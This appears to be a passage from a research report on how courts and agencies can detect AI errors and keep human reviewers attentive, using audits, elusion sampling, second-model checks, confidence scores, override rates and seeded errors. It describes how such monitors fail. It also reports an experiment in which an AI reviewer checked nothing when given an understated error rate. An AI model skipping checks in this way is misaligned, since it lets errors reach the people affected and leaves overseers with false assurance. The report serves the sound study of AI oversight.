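He may be too pessimistic about people. The Los Angeles students caught most of the AI's mistakes, and Berger and colleagues give reasons to think that many experiments made the task harder than it needs to be. This weakens the claim that people can't oversee an AI, but an agency that has never measured how well its own staff do this still can't assume they will catch mistakes, particularly if they work quickly and never learn how their decisions turned out.

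Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others, including letting the affected person be heard by a human and keeping someone ready to step in when the system fails. A caseworker who rarely corrects the AI may still be useful in those roles, but each role needs its own preparation. Someone whose job is to take over has to be able to decide cases without the AI, and may lose that ability if they spend all day approving its recommendations.

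Green's argument is hardest to defend when the alternative is doing nothing. The existing review in the Los Angeles audit caught so little that an AI tool could protect more defendants there, even with imperfect checking. Green can accept this, because his test requires that sort of evidence. The remaining disagreement is partly about what agencies would do if they couldn't cite a human checker. If they would refuse bad tools, the oversight rules cause the harm Green describes, but if they would use the same tools with nobody checking, catching even 30% of mistakes spares some people a wrong decision.

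## Detecting AI errors by sampling and cross-checking

A reviewer who has read the AI's output can't tell how often the AI is wrong, because their count leaves out the errors they overlooked. The institution needs evidence from several other methods, since each finds different errors. It can have someone decide a random sample of cases from the documents alone, read a sample of what the AI set aside, compare the AI's answers with those of another model or a fixed rule, and track how often people overturn the AI's recommendations.

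| Method | Errors of commission | Errors of omission | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind re-review | Yes | Yes | Rare faults, unless the sample is large |
| Elusion sample | No | Yes, if the AI left out a whole document or page | Mistakes about the documents it selected |
| Second model | Yes | Only if it works from the source documents | Errors that both models make |
| Rule-based check | Yes, of kinds that somebody anticipated | Only items missing from a fixed list | Anything that takes judgement |
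| Override rate | Those the reviewer notices | Rarely | Everything the reviewer overlooks |
| Appeals and complaints | Yes | Yes, if the person affected knows the facts | Errors that nobody contests |

### Blind re-review of a random sample

In a blind re-review, the institution draws finished cases at random and gives them to a second person, who reviews them unaided and without seeing the first decision. An arbiter settles any differences, as in a baseline study. The institution then compares the settled answers with the AI's original output, which it must have saved, to get the AI's error rate. Comparing the same answers with the decisions it issued gives the rate of escaped errors, those that remained after review. If the AI was wrong on 40 of 500 sampled cases and 15 of those errors escaped, the reviewers caught 25 of 40, or about 63%.

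Because the second reader starts from the documents, this method can find omissions as well as visible mistakes, but it is slow to find rare faults. Suppose a fault begins to spoil 2% of the default judgment requests in Los Angeles, which arrive at up to 577 a week, and the court re-reads 50 random requests each week. The chance that the court has drawn no spoiled request is 36% (0.98^50) after one week and 5% after three, by which time it has decided up to about 35 of them. At the 14.1 minutes per case that the law students needed for their reference answers, this audit would take nearly 12 hours a week.

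*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes running the same blind audit on work done with and without the AI, then comparing the difference in escaped errors with the time saved. In its example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. Over a hundred tasks, that is 1,800 minutes saved and three extra errors, so the tool is worthwhile only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. A court would struggle to express the harm of a wrongful judgment in staff minutes, but if it keeps a tool that lets through extra errors, it has implicitly decided that the time saved is worth them.

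### How many clean audits are enough

Sometimes an audit finds no errors at all, and the institution wants to know what it can claim. If the AI is wrong on a share q of cases, the chance that n random audits all come out clean is (1 − q)^n. To say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, that chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − q)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, holds because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and −ln(1 − q) is close to q when q is small.

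| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Reading time at 14.1 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 14 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 70 hours |
| 0.5% | 598 | 141 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 704 hours |

A single error raises the requirement from about 3/q audits to about 4.7/q, and two errors raise it to about 6.3/q. A good tool will often fail the clean-run test. If its true error rate is half of q, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3/q audits without an error.

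Lijo uses the rule to work out when a worker could reasonably stop checking an AI's drafts. In his model, a defect takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, and missing one loses 600 minutes. Checking therefore takes more time than it saves when fewer than 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts are defective. Showing that the AI's defect rate is below that threshold takes 352 audited drafts with no defects.

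A model update restarts the audit count, because the formula assumes that every audited case came from the same tool with the same error rate. Audits of the old model can't establish the new model's error rate, which may be higher. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default ChatGPT models and checked over 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models pointed to no real case or to a case with a different name. This fell to 1.23% with the mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. A law firm that had measured a citation error rate below 2% in 2024 would have been wrong to assume the same rate after the update to GPT-5.1.

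New instructions, different search settings or a new type of file also restart the count. A change in the law can restart it too. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that a tool that hasn't changed can start giving outdated answers when a court overrules a case. He also warns that performance can shift within a single named version, which is a reason to keep auditing even when the vendor has announced no changes.

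Old audit files are still useful for a quick test of the new version. But if staff rewrote the AI's instructions after seeing its mistakes on those files, good results on the same files are weak evidence that it will do well on new ones. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) limits its statistical guarantees to audits using cases that didn't help to redesign the tool.

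### Elusion samples

When an AI sorts documents, people usually read the ones it selects, so the mistakes most likely to go unnoticed are among the documents it set aside. Reading the selected documents, however carefully, can't reveal how many relevant ones were set aside. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing a case in which none of the set-aside documents are relevant with one in which all of them are. People who read only the selected documents see the same thing in both cases, so no calculation from their results can tell the two apart.

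Suppose an AI selects 10,000 of 100,000 documents. People read all 10,000 and find 8,000 relevant. They then read a random elusion sample of 1,500 from the 90,000 set aside and find six relevant documents.

- The elusion rate, the share of the set-aside pile that is relevant, is 6 ÷ 1,500, or 0.4%.
- The estimated number of missed documents is 0.4% of 90,000, or 360.
- The estimated recall is 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + 360), or about 96%.

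The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 in 1,500 runs from about 0.15% to 0.87%. That means between about 130 and 780 missed documents and recall between 91% and 98%.

A low elusion rate doesn't guarantee high recall. If the AI had found only 400 relevant documents instead of 8,000, it would have missed nearly half of the relevant documents at the same 0.4% elusion rate. Practitioners have often confused the two measures. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes a fixation in e-discovery on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion with a margin of error of two percentage points. In the example, two percentage points of 90,000 documents is 1,800, and missing that many on top of the estimated 360 would lower recall to 79%. The real interval would be narrower, because the margin is only as wide as two points when half the pile is relevant,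 but it has to be calculated from the sample's actual counts. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises vendors and commentators for implying that a sample's margin of error also applies to recall.

A sample that finds no relevant documents can also mislead. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) explains that it gives an estimated recall of 100%, even when the sample is small. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which auditors read 300 of 70,000 set-aside documents and find none relevant. At 97.5% confidence, the AI may still have missed up to 853 relevant documents. That limit rises to 1,287 if the sample contains one relevant document, and to 1,668 if it contains two. Suppose the auditors find none, but also sample the 30,000 selected documents instead of reading them all, and 100 of the 500 they read are relevant. The two samples together then put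 the lower limit on recall at only 85%.

These calculations assume that the people reading the sample recognise every relevant document in it. If they recognise only a share s, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the upper limit on missed documents by s. In the opioid litigation, junior lawyers accepted 66% of the documents that the senior expert accepted. At that rate, the 780 in the example becomes about 1,180, and the bottom of the recall interval falls from 91% to 87%, even if the 8,000 is right. It therefore makes sense to give the elusion sample to the most experienced readers.

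Lawyers already use such samples routinely. In *AI and the evolution of document review and production*, McQuillen and McCann (2026) of the Australian law firm MinterEllison describe reviewing a sample of the documents that the software predicts to be irrelevant. They say that parties can typically stop reviewing once recall reaches 80% to 85%. Whether that is enough depends on the setting. A debt court that used an AI to pick out defective requests and stopped at 80% recall would accept a wrongful judgment in one in five defective cases.

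### Why these methods don't certify a summary

Williams argues that the methods courts accept for e-discovery don't carry over to AI-written text. E-discovery sorts a fixed set of documents, people can check the label on a sampled document at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate, so a court can compare a measured recall of 85% directly with that standard. But finding out what a summary of an asylum interview left out requires reading the whole transcript, and an applicant whose account of torture is missing isn't helped if 99% of other summaries were complete.

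Williams goes too far, though, in saying that statistical methods don't apply to generated documents. An agency that produces thousands of summaries can estimate the share that are faulty by having people check a random sample against the transcripts, provided it first defines a fault. Each checker should list the important facts before opening the summary, so that the summary doesn't influence the list. Ruling out a 1% fault rate would require 299 checks that find no faults. These would take about 360 hours at 72 minutes per transcript, roughly the time officials in the Home Office pilot needed without summaries. The agency would then have a fault rate for the tool but would not know whether any particular summary was complete.

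When an AI first selects pages and then writes from them, some omissions are easier to measure because selecting pages is a sorting task. With the Los Angeles tool, auditors could sample the pages it didn't retrieve and count how many contained evidence needed for the right answer. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe this use of elusion sampling. The method can't find evidence that the AI retrieved and then ignored.

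Reviewers can also have the AI score documents instead of summarizing them. McQuillen and McCann say that large-scale document review typically limits the AI to a yes-or-no score for each document, and that lawyers can rank and sample the results as they did with older software.

### Checking with a second model

Sampling covers only a fraction of cases, while a second model can check all of them. How much that helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each misses 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, 1% of defects (10% × 10%) get past both. If they miss the same defects, 10% get past both and the second model catches nothing new. If the second model misses 60% of the defects that the first one missed, 6% get past both.

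Several measurements suggest that models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both models with better ones may therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones more likely to coincide.

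Newer models show the same problem with legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and a vote among 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors were independent. Some of the shared errors came from the questions, a few of which referred to a document the models didn't have. The models also answered from memory, so they might share fewer errors when reading a case file.

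Disagreement between models is more useful for flagging questions for human review than for choosing answers by vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, so sending every disagreement to a person would have left at most five wrong answers unflagged. But that person would have had to answer at least 205 of the 305 questions, or about two-thirds. Using only two models would produce fewer disagreements but miss more errors that the models share.

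An institution can measure how much two models' errors overlap by running both on the cases from its baseline study. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. For yes-or-no decisions by two models that each err on 10% of files, the result is about 5% if their errors are independent and 100% if the models make all the same errors. People have to supply the correct answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

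The second model should do the whole task from the source documents. If it only checks the first model's text, it will mostly find mistakes in what the text says rather than omissions, and what people tell it about the first model can weaken the check. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate.

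Models can be good at checking a specific claim if they have the right source. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models full decisions of New York's highest court and 3,396 claims about them, most of which another model had been used to make false or unsupported. The best models classified up to 97% of the claims correctly. They had more trouble noticing when a decision didn't mention something in a claim than when it contradicted the claim.

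Results were worse when the model had to find the sources itself. Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score implies that only about 41% of its warnings pointed to real errors. It reliably caught citations to cases that didn't exist, but caught only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because it lacked access to page numbers. A clerk who receives mostly false warnings may soon stop reading them carefully.

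### Rule-based checks

A fixed rule is less flexible than a second model, but its mistakes are less likely to match the AI's. A program can find invented cases by looking up each cited case in a legal database and comparing the names. A debt court could have a program add the legal time limit to the date of last payment and compare the result with the filing date. This catches a wrong calculation, but the payment date needs to come from the original exhibit, because if the AI supplied the date and misread it, the program will repeat the mistake.

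Rules also miss errors that look correct in form. Manrique and colleagues report that only about half of the legal provisions their models cited in written answers were correct. The others either didn't exist or didn't apply, and a database search would catch only the nonexistent ones.

### Confidence scores and abstention

Many AI systems can attach a confidence score to an answer. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 90% of answers scored 0.9 are correct. An institution can then set a threshold and send every case that scores below it to a person for unaided review. Some systems also abstain, or give no answer, when they find too little evidence, much as the Los Angeles tool flagged requirements for which it lacked enough evidence.

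Even when an AI's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, some wrong answers will score above the threshold for human review. Suppose, for example, that 700 of 1,000 files score above a threshold of 0.9, with an average score of 0.96. About 28 of those 700 answers are wrong, and reviewers can't tell from the threshold which ones. Raising it would send some of them to human reviewers, along with more files that the AI got right.

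Confidence scores are often too high on the answers that matter. Williams cites earlier research showing that language models' confidence tracked their accuracy poorly on legal questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions, and all four got six of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, their confidence averaged about 0.85 and 0.78. The sample was very small, but answers with those scores would pass both a threshold of 0.75 and a cross-check between the two models. Scores can also be too high when a case file lacks an important exhibit, because nothing in the remaining pages necessarily lowers them.

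Auditors can catch high-confidence mistakes by including high-scoring cases in the blind re-review. They can divide cases into score bands, compare the scores in each band with the share of correct answers, and read more cases from the bands where they expect errors. They then have to weight the results, as with an enriched sample. McQuillen and McCann describe mid-range scores as marking the documents whose classification is uncertain. Those documents are an obvious place for lawyers to look, but a check limited to that range would miss high-confidence mistakes.

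### Overrides, appeals and complaints

The override rate, the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject, costs almost nothing to collect. With the AI's error rate e, acceptance share a and catch rate c as before,

override rate = (1 − e)(1 − a) + ec

Suppose reviewers override 1% of the AI's recommendations and never override a correct one. The AI could be wrong on 1% of files, with reviewers catching every error, or wrong on 10%, with reviewers catching a tenth of the errors. In 1,000 files, reviewers would miss no errors in the first case and 90 in the second. Williams makes the same point about acceptance rates, which can be high because the tool is reliable or because the reviewer is lenient.

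An override rate near zero shows that reviewers are changing very few decisions, which limits how many errors they can have corrected. If a blind re-review finds that the AI is wrong on 10% of files and reviewers override only 1%, their catch rate can't be higher than 10%. Planting known errors in the work is another way to measure the catch rate. A jump in the override rate from 2% to 6% after a model update is a good reason to investigate. If the office assigns cases at random, a reviewer who never overrides the AI while colleagues reject 5% of its recommendations is probably reading less carefully.

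Appeals and complaints come from people who may know what a document should contain. An asylum applicant who reads the reasons for a refusal can notice that an important event is missing, even though the official who relied on the summary couldn't. But these challenges arrive late and depend on who is able to object. In Los Angeles, where few defendants respond, hardly anyone would report a wrong "Satisfied", while debt buyers would have good reason to complain about wrong refusals. A court that adjusted its AI in response to complaints would therefore tend to make it more lenient towards plaintiffs. Complaint counts are better treated as a minimum number of errors. Liu and colleagues identified over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, but that total excludes filings whose fabrications nobody noticed.

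## Keeping reviewers attentive when the AI is usually right

Audits can show that reviewers are missing the AI's errors, but the remedy depends on why they miss them. Some lose concentration after hours of reading. Others overlook errors because errors are rare, or decide that the AI is too reliable to need close checking. Rest breaks may restore concentration, but they won't change how closely a reviewer checks if he or she thinks checking wastes time.

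### Long hours and rare errors

People notice fewer signals the longer they keep watch, an effect called vigilance decline. Laboratory studies of this effect apply only loosely to document review. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, participants in those studies watched for signals that appeared briefly, while a radiologist examines an image that stays in view until they move on. A court file also stays in view, so a clerk whose attention has drifted can reread the page if they notice the lapse.

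Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured such lapses in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls, and after a quarter of the searches they reported whether they had been thinking about something else. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. People were less accurate when their minds wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering explained most of the extra misses when the T was rare. The result depends on people's own reports and needs repeating. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that no T was there, which suggests that an office could mistake mind wandering for careful review if it judges attention by minutes per file.

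In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation in which one threshold governs how long people search before giving up and another governs how much evidence they want before reporting a target. When targets are rare, people tend to stop sooner and demand more evidence.

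Experts miss rare targets too. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. How often each kind of target appears also matters. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the audited Los Angeles cases, 4% had defects that should have barred judgment. That total covers several kinds of defect, and a clerk might see the rarest kind once a year.

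The people in these experiments were all looking at images, so the results can't show how much rarity increases misses in documents. It probably does increase them, because a reader can also give up early, for instance after 20 of a file's 55 pages.

### When checking less is a reasonable choice

A reviewer who checks less may be neither tired nor careless. Suppose the AI is wrong on a share q of files. When a file contains an error, finding it takes κ minutes on average, repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs D minutes of later work. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory in which V minutes of checking will find an error that is present with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). The expected cost of a file is then

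cost = V + q[(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + e^(−V/κ)D]

Checking pays for as long as each extra minute saves more than a minute of expected later work. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best checking time:

V* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(D − R)

If q is below q†, the best checking time is zero. Lijo's figures of κ = 5, R = 10 and D = 600 give the 0.85% threshold mentioned earlier.

| AI error rate | Best checking time per file | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 files |
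|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, the imaginary reviewer spends 15 fewer minutes on each file and lets through as many errors as before. The catch rate, which is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer finds, drops from 96% to 15%, even though this reviewer is never distracted and knows the AI's error rate exactly. A falling catch rate is therefore weak evidence that staff have become lazy.

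Far more errors escape when the reviewer underestimates the error rate q. If the true rate is 5% and the reviewer believes it is 0.5%, they check nothing, and 50 errors per 1,000 files escape instead of about 8. Skipping the checks appears to save nine minutes a file, but the total expected loss, measured in minutes, rises from about 14 to 30 a file. Overestimating the rate tenfold does less harm, wasting about 7 minutes a file in this example, compared with the more than 33 that a tenfold underestimate can waste.

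The reviewer may also have a much lower D than the institution. If a clerk rarely hears about wrongful judgments and expects an escaped error to take up only an hour of their time, their threshold is 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%, and they have no personal reason to check an AI that is wrong on 5% of files. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that motivating people to stay vigilant costs more as AI errors become rarer, and that professional norms alone are not enough.

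Incentives and immediate feedback seem to help somewhat. In an experiment with 450 people reported in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, half received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the AI's faulty advice, compared with 20% without the bonus and feedback, but still accepted more than half of it. Because they received the bonus and feedback together, it's unclear which one helped.

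### How trust builds up before the AI errs

Most reviewers aren't told the AI's error rate, so they estimate it from the errors they find. In the checking model, suppose the true rate is 3% and the reviewer starts out knowing it. They check each file for 6.3 minutes and catch 72% of the errors, so the AI appears to be wrong on about 2.2% of files. They therefore cut checking to 4.7 minutes a file and catch 61%, which makes the AI appear better still. After seven such rounds, they stop checking. At a true rate of 5%, the decline in checking time levels off, with about 11 errors per 1,000 files going uncaught. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism requires only that reviewers learn from the errors they notice.

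In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his experiments, which found a similar pattern in people. Tools that gave direct answers led to more reliance over time than tools that supported people's own deliberation. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it's hard to say how strong the effect was. Qian and Wexler (2024) also found that participants at every level of expertise depended more on AI as a task went on. A pilot that tests reviewers in their first week could therefore overstate how well they will check in their sixth month.

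A better AI may even lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality for judging applicants' maths ability from their résumés. Collins reports in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did worse than those with the weaker AI. This fits the checking model, in which reviewers weigh whether checking is worthwhile, but the recruiters may simply have stopped paying attention.

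The 2026 test of the model used AI reviewers, not people. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check drafts of financial briefs, with instructions that counted each lookup as three minutes and each escaped error as ten hours. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose. The model predicts a gradual increase, but the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, checking dropped, mostly because the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. All the errors that escaped were in lines it never looked up. Warning it to treat the stated rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

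Those results may be useful to an office that has one AI check another. They aren't direct evidence about clerks, whose instructions don't state how serious an error would be.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's

A reviewer can write down an answer from the documents before seeing the AI's recommendation. This should make the reviewer less likely to stay close to an existing answer, as the Greek teachers did with a mark they could have corrected by counting. It also means that the reviewer has read the file even if the AI is right.

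The evidence that this helps people catch errors is mostly indirect. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites two relevant results, but neither concerns catching a wrong recommendation. In one experiment, students who had to produce ideas before consulting a language model did no better at first but gained the most on a later task without AI. In another study, people who had enough time and began their work without a model did better work overall and remembered more of the material.

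The first study by Recchia and colleagues comes closer, because its participants answered each question alone before discussing it with the AI. They still caught fewer than half of the AI's errors and rejected some of its correct answers, so committing to an answer may make people resist good advice as well as bad. No group consulted the AI first, so we don't know whether answering alone first helped.

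The extra time is easier to estimate. The Los Angeles students took about 5.8 minutes a case without AI. At that pace, judging every case before seeing the AI's output would use up all the time the AI saves. Doing so for a random tenth of 30,000 requests would add at most about 290 hours a year. The software has to choose those cases and hide everything the AI produced until the reviewer has saved an answer.

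The saved answers also help measure over-reliance. Once an audit has established the right answers, the office can count how often a reviewer changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's, and compare that with how often the AI helped the same reviewer correct a wrong answer. This avoids comparing different people, although reviewers who know they must answer first may read more carefully than usual.

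### Other prompts that force thought

Software can also make people think by having them do some of the work before the AI does. Kewenig and colleagues had 297 workers write two briefs with AI help. For the first brief, some used an interface that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. This group wrote better briefs, and the advantage lasted into the second brief, when the prompts were gone. They also found the task more demanding and rated the AI less helpful, so an office that chose its software by staff satisfaction might reject the version that worked better.

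That experiment measured writing quality, not whether people caught mistakes. A comparable prompt for document review would have the clerk name the fact that would defeat the claim and say where in the file it should appear. A clerk can tick a box that says only "Have you checked the source?" without much thought.

*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment in which highlights helped people catch inaccuracies in AI-written text. The version with the most highlighting added 43% to the time for one task and 61% for another, while a version that highlighted only errors added no significant time. The office couldn't highlight only errors in daily use, because it doesn't know where they are. A second model could flag likely errors, but it would miss those it shares with the first, and readers might assume that unmarked text is correct.

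### Citations to the exact source passage

Citations help by making errors quicker to find, which is one of the few changes in the model that both saves time and improves decisions. If the AI is wrong on 5% of files and a link to the right page reduces κ from 5 minutes to 2, the best checking time falls from 8.9 minutes to 5.4, and the errors reviewers miss fall from about 8 per 1,000 files to about 3.

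The Los Angeles trial is the best evidence on legal files, but the students who had linked quotations also saw the AI's verdicts, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the links.

People don't always open a citation before trusting it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study whose participants said they scanned chatbots' citations for outlets such as the New York Times as a quick way to judge credibility. A clerk could similarly trust a claim because it cites "sworn declaration, page 14". Showing the passage itself beside the AI's claim lets the clerk see whether it supports the claim without having to click.

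Citations may make errors of omission harder to catch, because a clerk who feels finished after confirming the quotation may search less carefully for an exhibit that contradicts it. It therefore seems sensible to link each legal requirement to the exhibits where contrary evidence usually appears, whether or not the AI cited them.

### Seeded errors with feedback

Seeded errors are known mistakes that an office places in the work on purpose, either to measure reviewers' attention or to sustain it. Airport security has long done something similar. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes threat image projection, which many countries require for baggage screening. The system inserts a picture of a weapon or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that the threat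 was artificial. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard have to retrain.

Becker and colleagues then tested whether such images also help people find real targets. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 ordinary displays, 10% of which contained one. Students found more of the ordinary targets when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, whether scattered through the session or grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed below 2.2%. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, seeding raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

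The eye movements suggest why. When no target was present, people looked at about as many items as before, but they looked first at items resembling the target the researchers had seeded most often. But in the second experiment, where people searched for both a T and an O, seeding displays with only one of the letters made them no better at finding the other. If the same holds for documents, an office that plants only wrong dates will train its staff to find wrong dates but not missing exhibits, which would need their own seeded examples.

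Both experiments also used a high proportion of seeded displays, one in six in the first and one in four in the second. A debt court seeding one file in six would add 20% to its workload. Nobody knows whether seeding one in 50 would have much effect on attention.

Other research is less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve rare-target search. The only one that worked was giving searchers bursts in which targets were common and they got feedback, but this also increased false alarms. In mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each scan. Inserting a few known cases costs less than a second reader, though, so it could still be worthwhile where an office can't afford two.

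Feedback after every file might make reviewers miss more errors. Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which people missed more rare targets when they learned the result of every search, apparently because a long run of "correct, nothing there" taught them to expect nothing. This complicates the earlier finding by Berger and colleagues that people working with AI tended to do better when they learned the right answers. If the AI is wrong on 2% of files, feedback on every file mostly confirms that trusting it was right. Limiting feedback to seeded errors and real errors found in audits avoids this.

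Seeding is better supported as a way to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose an office plants 50 errors in a month and reviewers catch 30. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. If reviewers also corrected 60 real AI errors that month, the AI probably made about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, and reviewers missed about 40. The ends of the interval give a range of about 23 to 70 missed errors.

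Fifty seeded errors are too few to tell much about individual reviewers. If ten reviewers get five each, one who catches three could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. An office would need months of results before it could fairly send anyone for retraining, as airports do.

The estimate also assumes that seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones, but they are often easier to find. Someone who changes a date in an AI summary may leave the explanation and citation unchanged, so the summary contradicts itself. An AI that has misread a date usually writes an explanation that matches the wrong date. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the errors that replaced a figure with another company's, which left the same number twice in the draft, and 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Real errors also tend to occur in difficult files, such as a poor scan or a file with two conflicting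 exhibits, while a person planting errors may choose files at random.

If reviewers caught 45% of real errors, the 60 corrections would imply about 133 errors, with 73 missed, nearly double the first estimate. The best errors to seed are therefore the AI's own past mistakes, in their original wording and files. An office can find these through sample audits, which also give an independent catch rate to compare with the seeded one.

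An office that plants errors to test its reviewers must remove them before a decision goes out. Using closed cases under new file numbers is safer than altering live ones. Staff should know that the office runs these tests, since a clerk who discovers a secret one may reasonably wonder what else the office has altered.

### Caseload limits and rotation

None of these measures will help much if reviewers have too little time. With κ at 5 minutes, a clerk who spends four minutes checking each file catches 55% of the AI's errors. If the court doubles the caseload because it has the AI, but doesn't add staff, the clerk has two minutes per file and catches 33%. At an AI error rate of 5%, the number of errors the clerk misses rises from 22 in 1,000 files to 67 in 2,000.

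In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share that received a human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review grew from about 19% to 84%.

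The volume of pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review, and the extra work received less scrutiny. For every 100 changes in the earlier period there were about 310 in the later one, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

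Whether this did any harm is less clear. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, although that measure misses defects that nobody noticed. Some of the decline in human review was deliberate, because late in the study the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. When He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, the two were about equally likely to get a human review, and the AI-written ones drew slightly more comments. This suggests that volume and company policy caused the decline in human review more than reviewers' trust in AI-written code did.

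Evidence from a second data set is also mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

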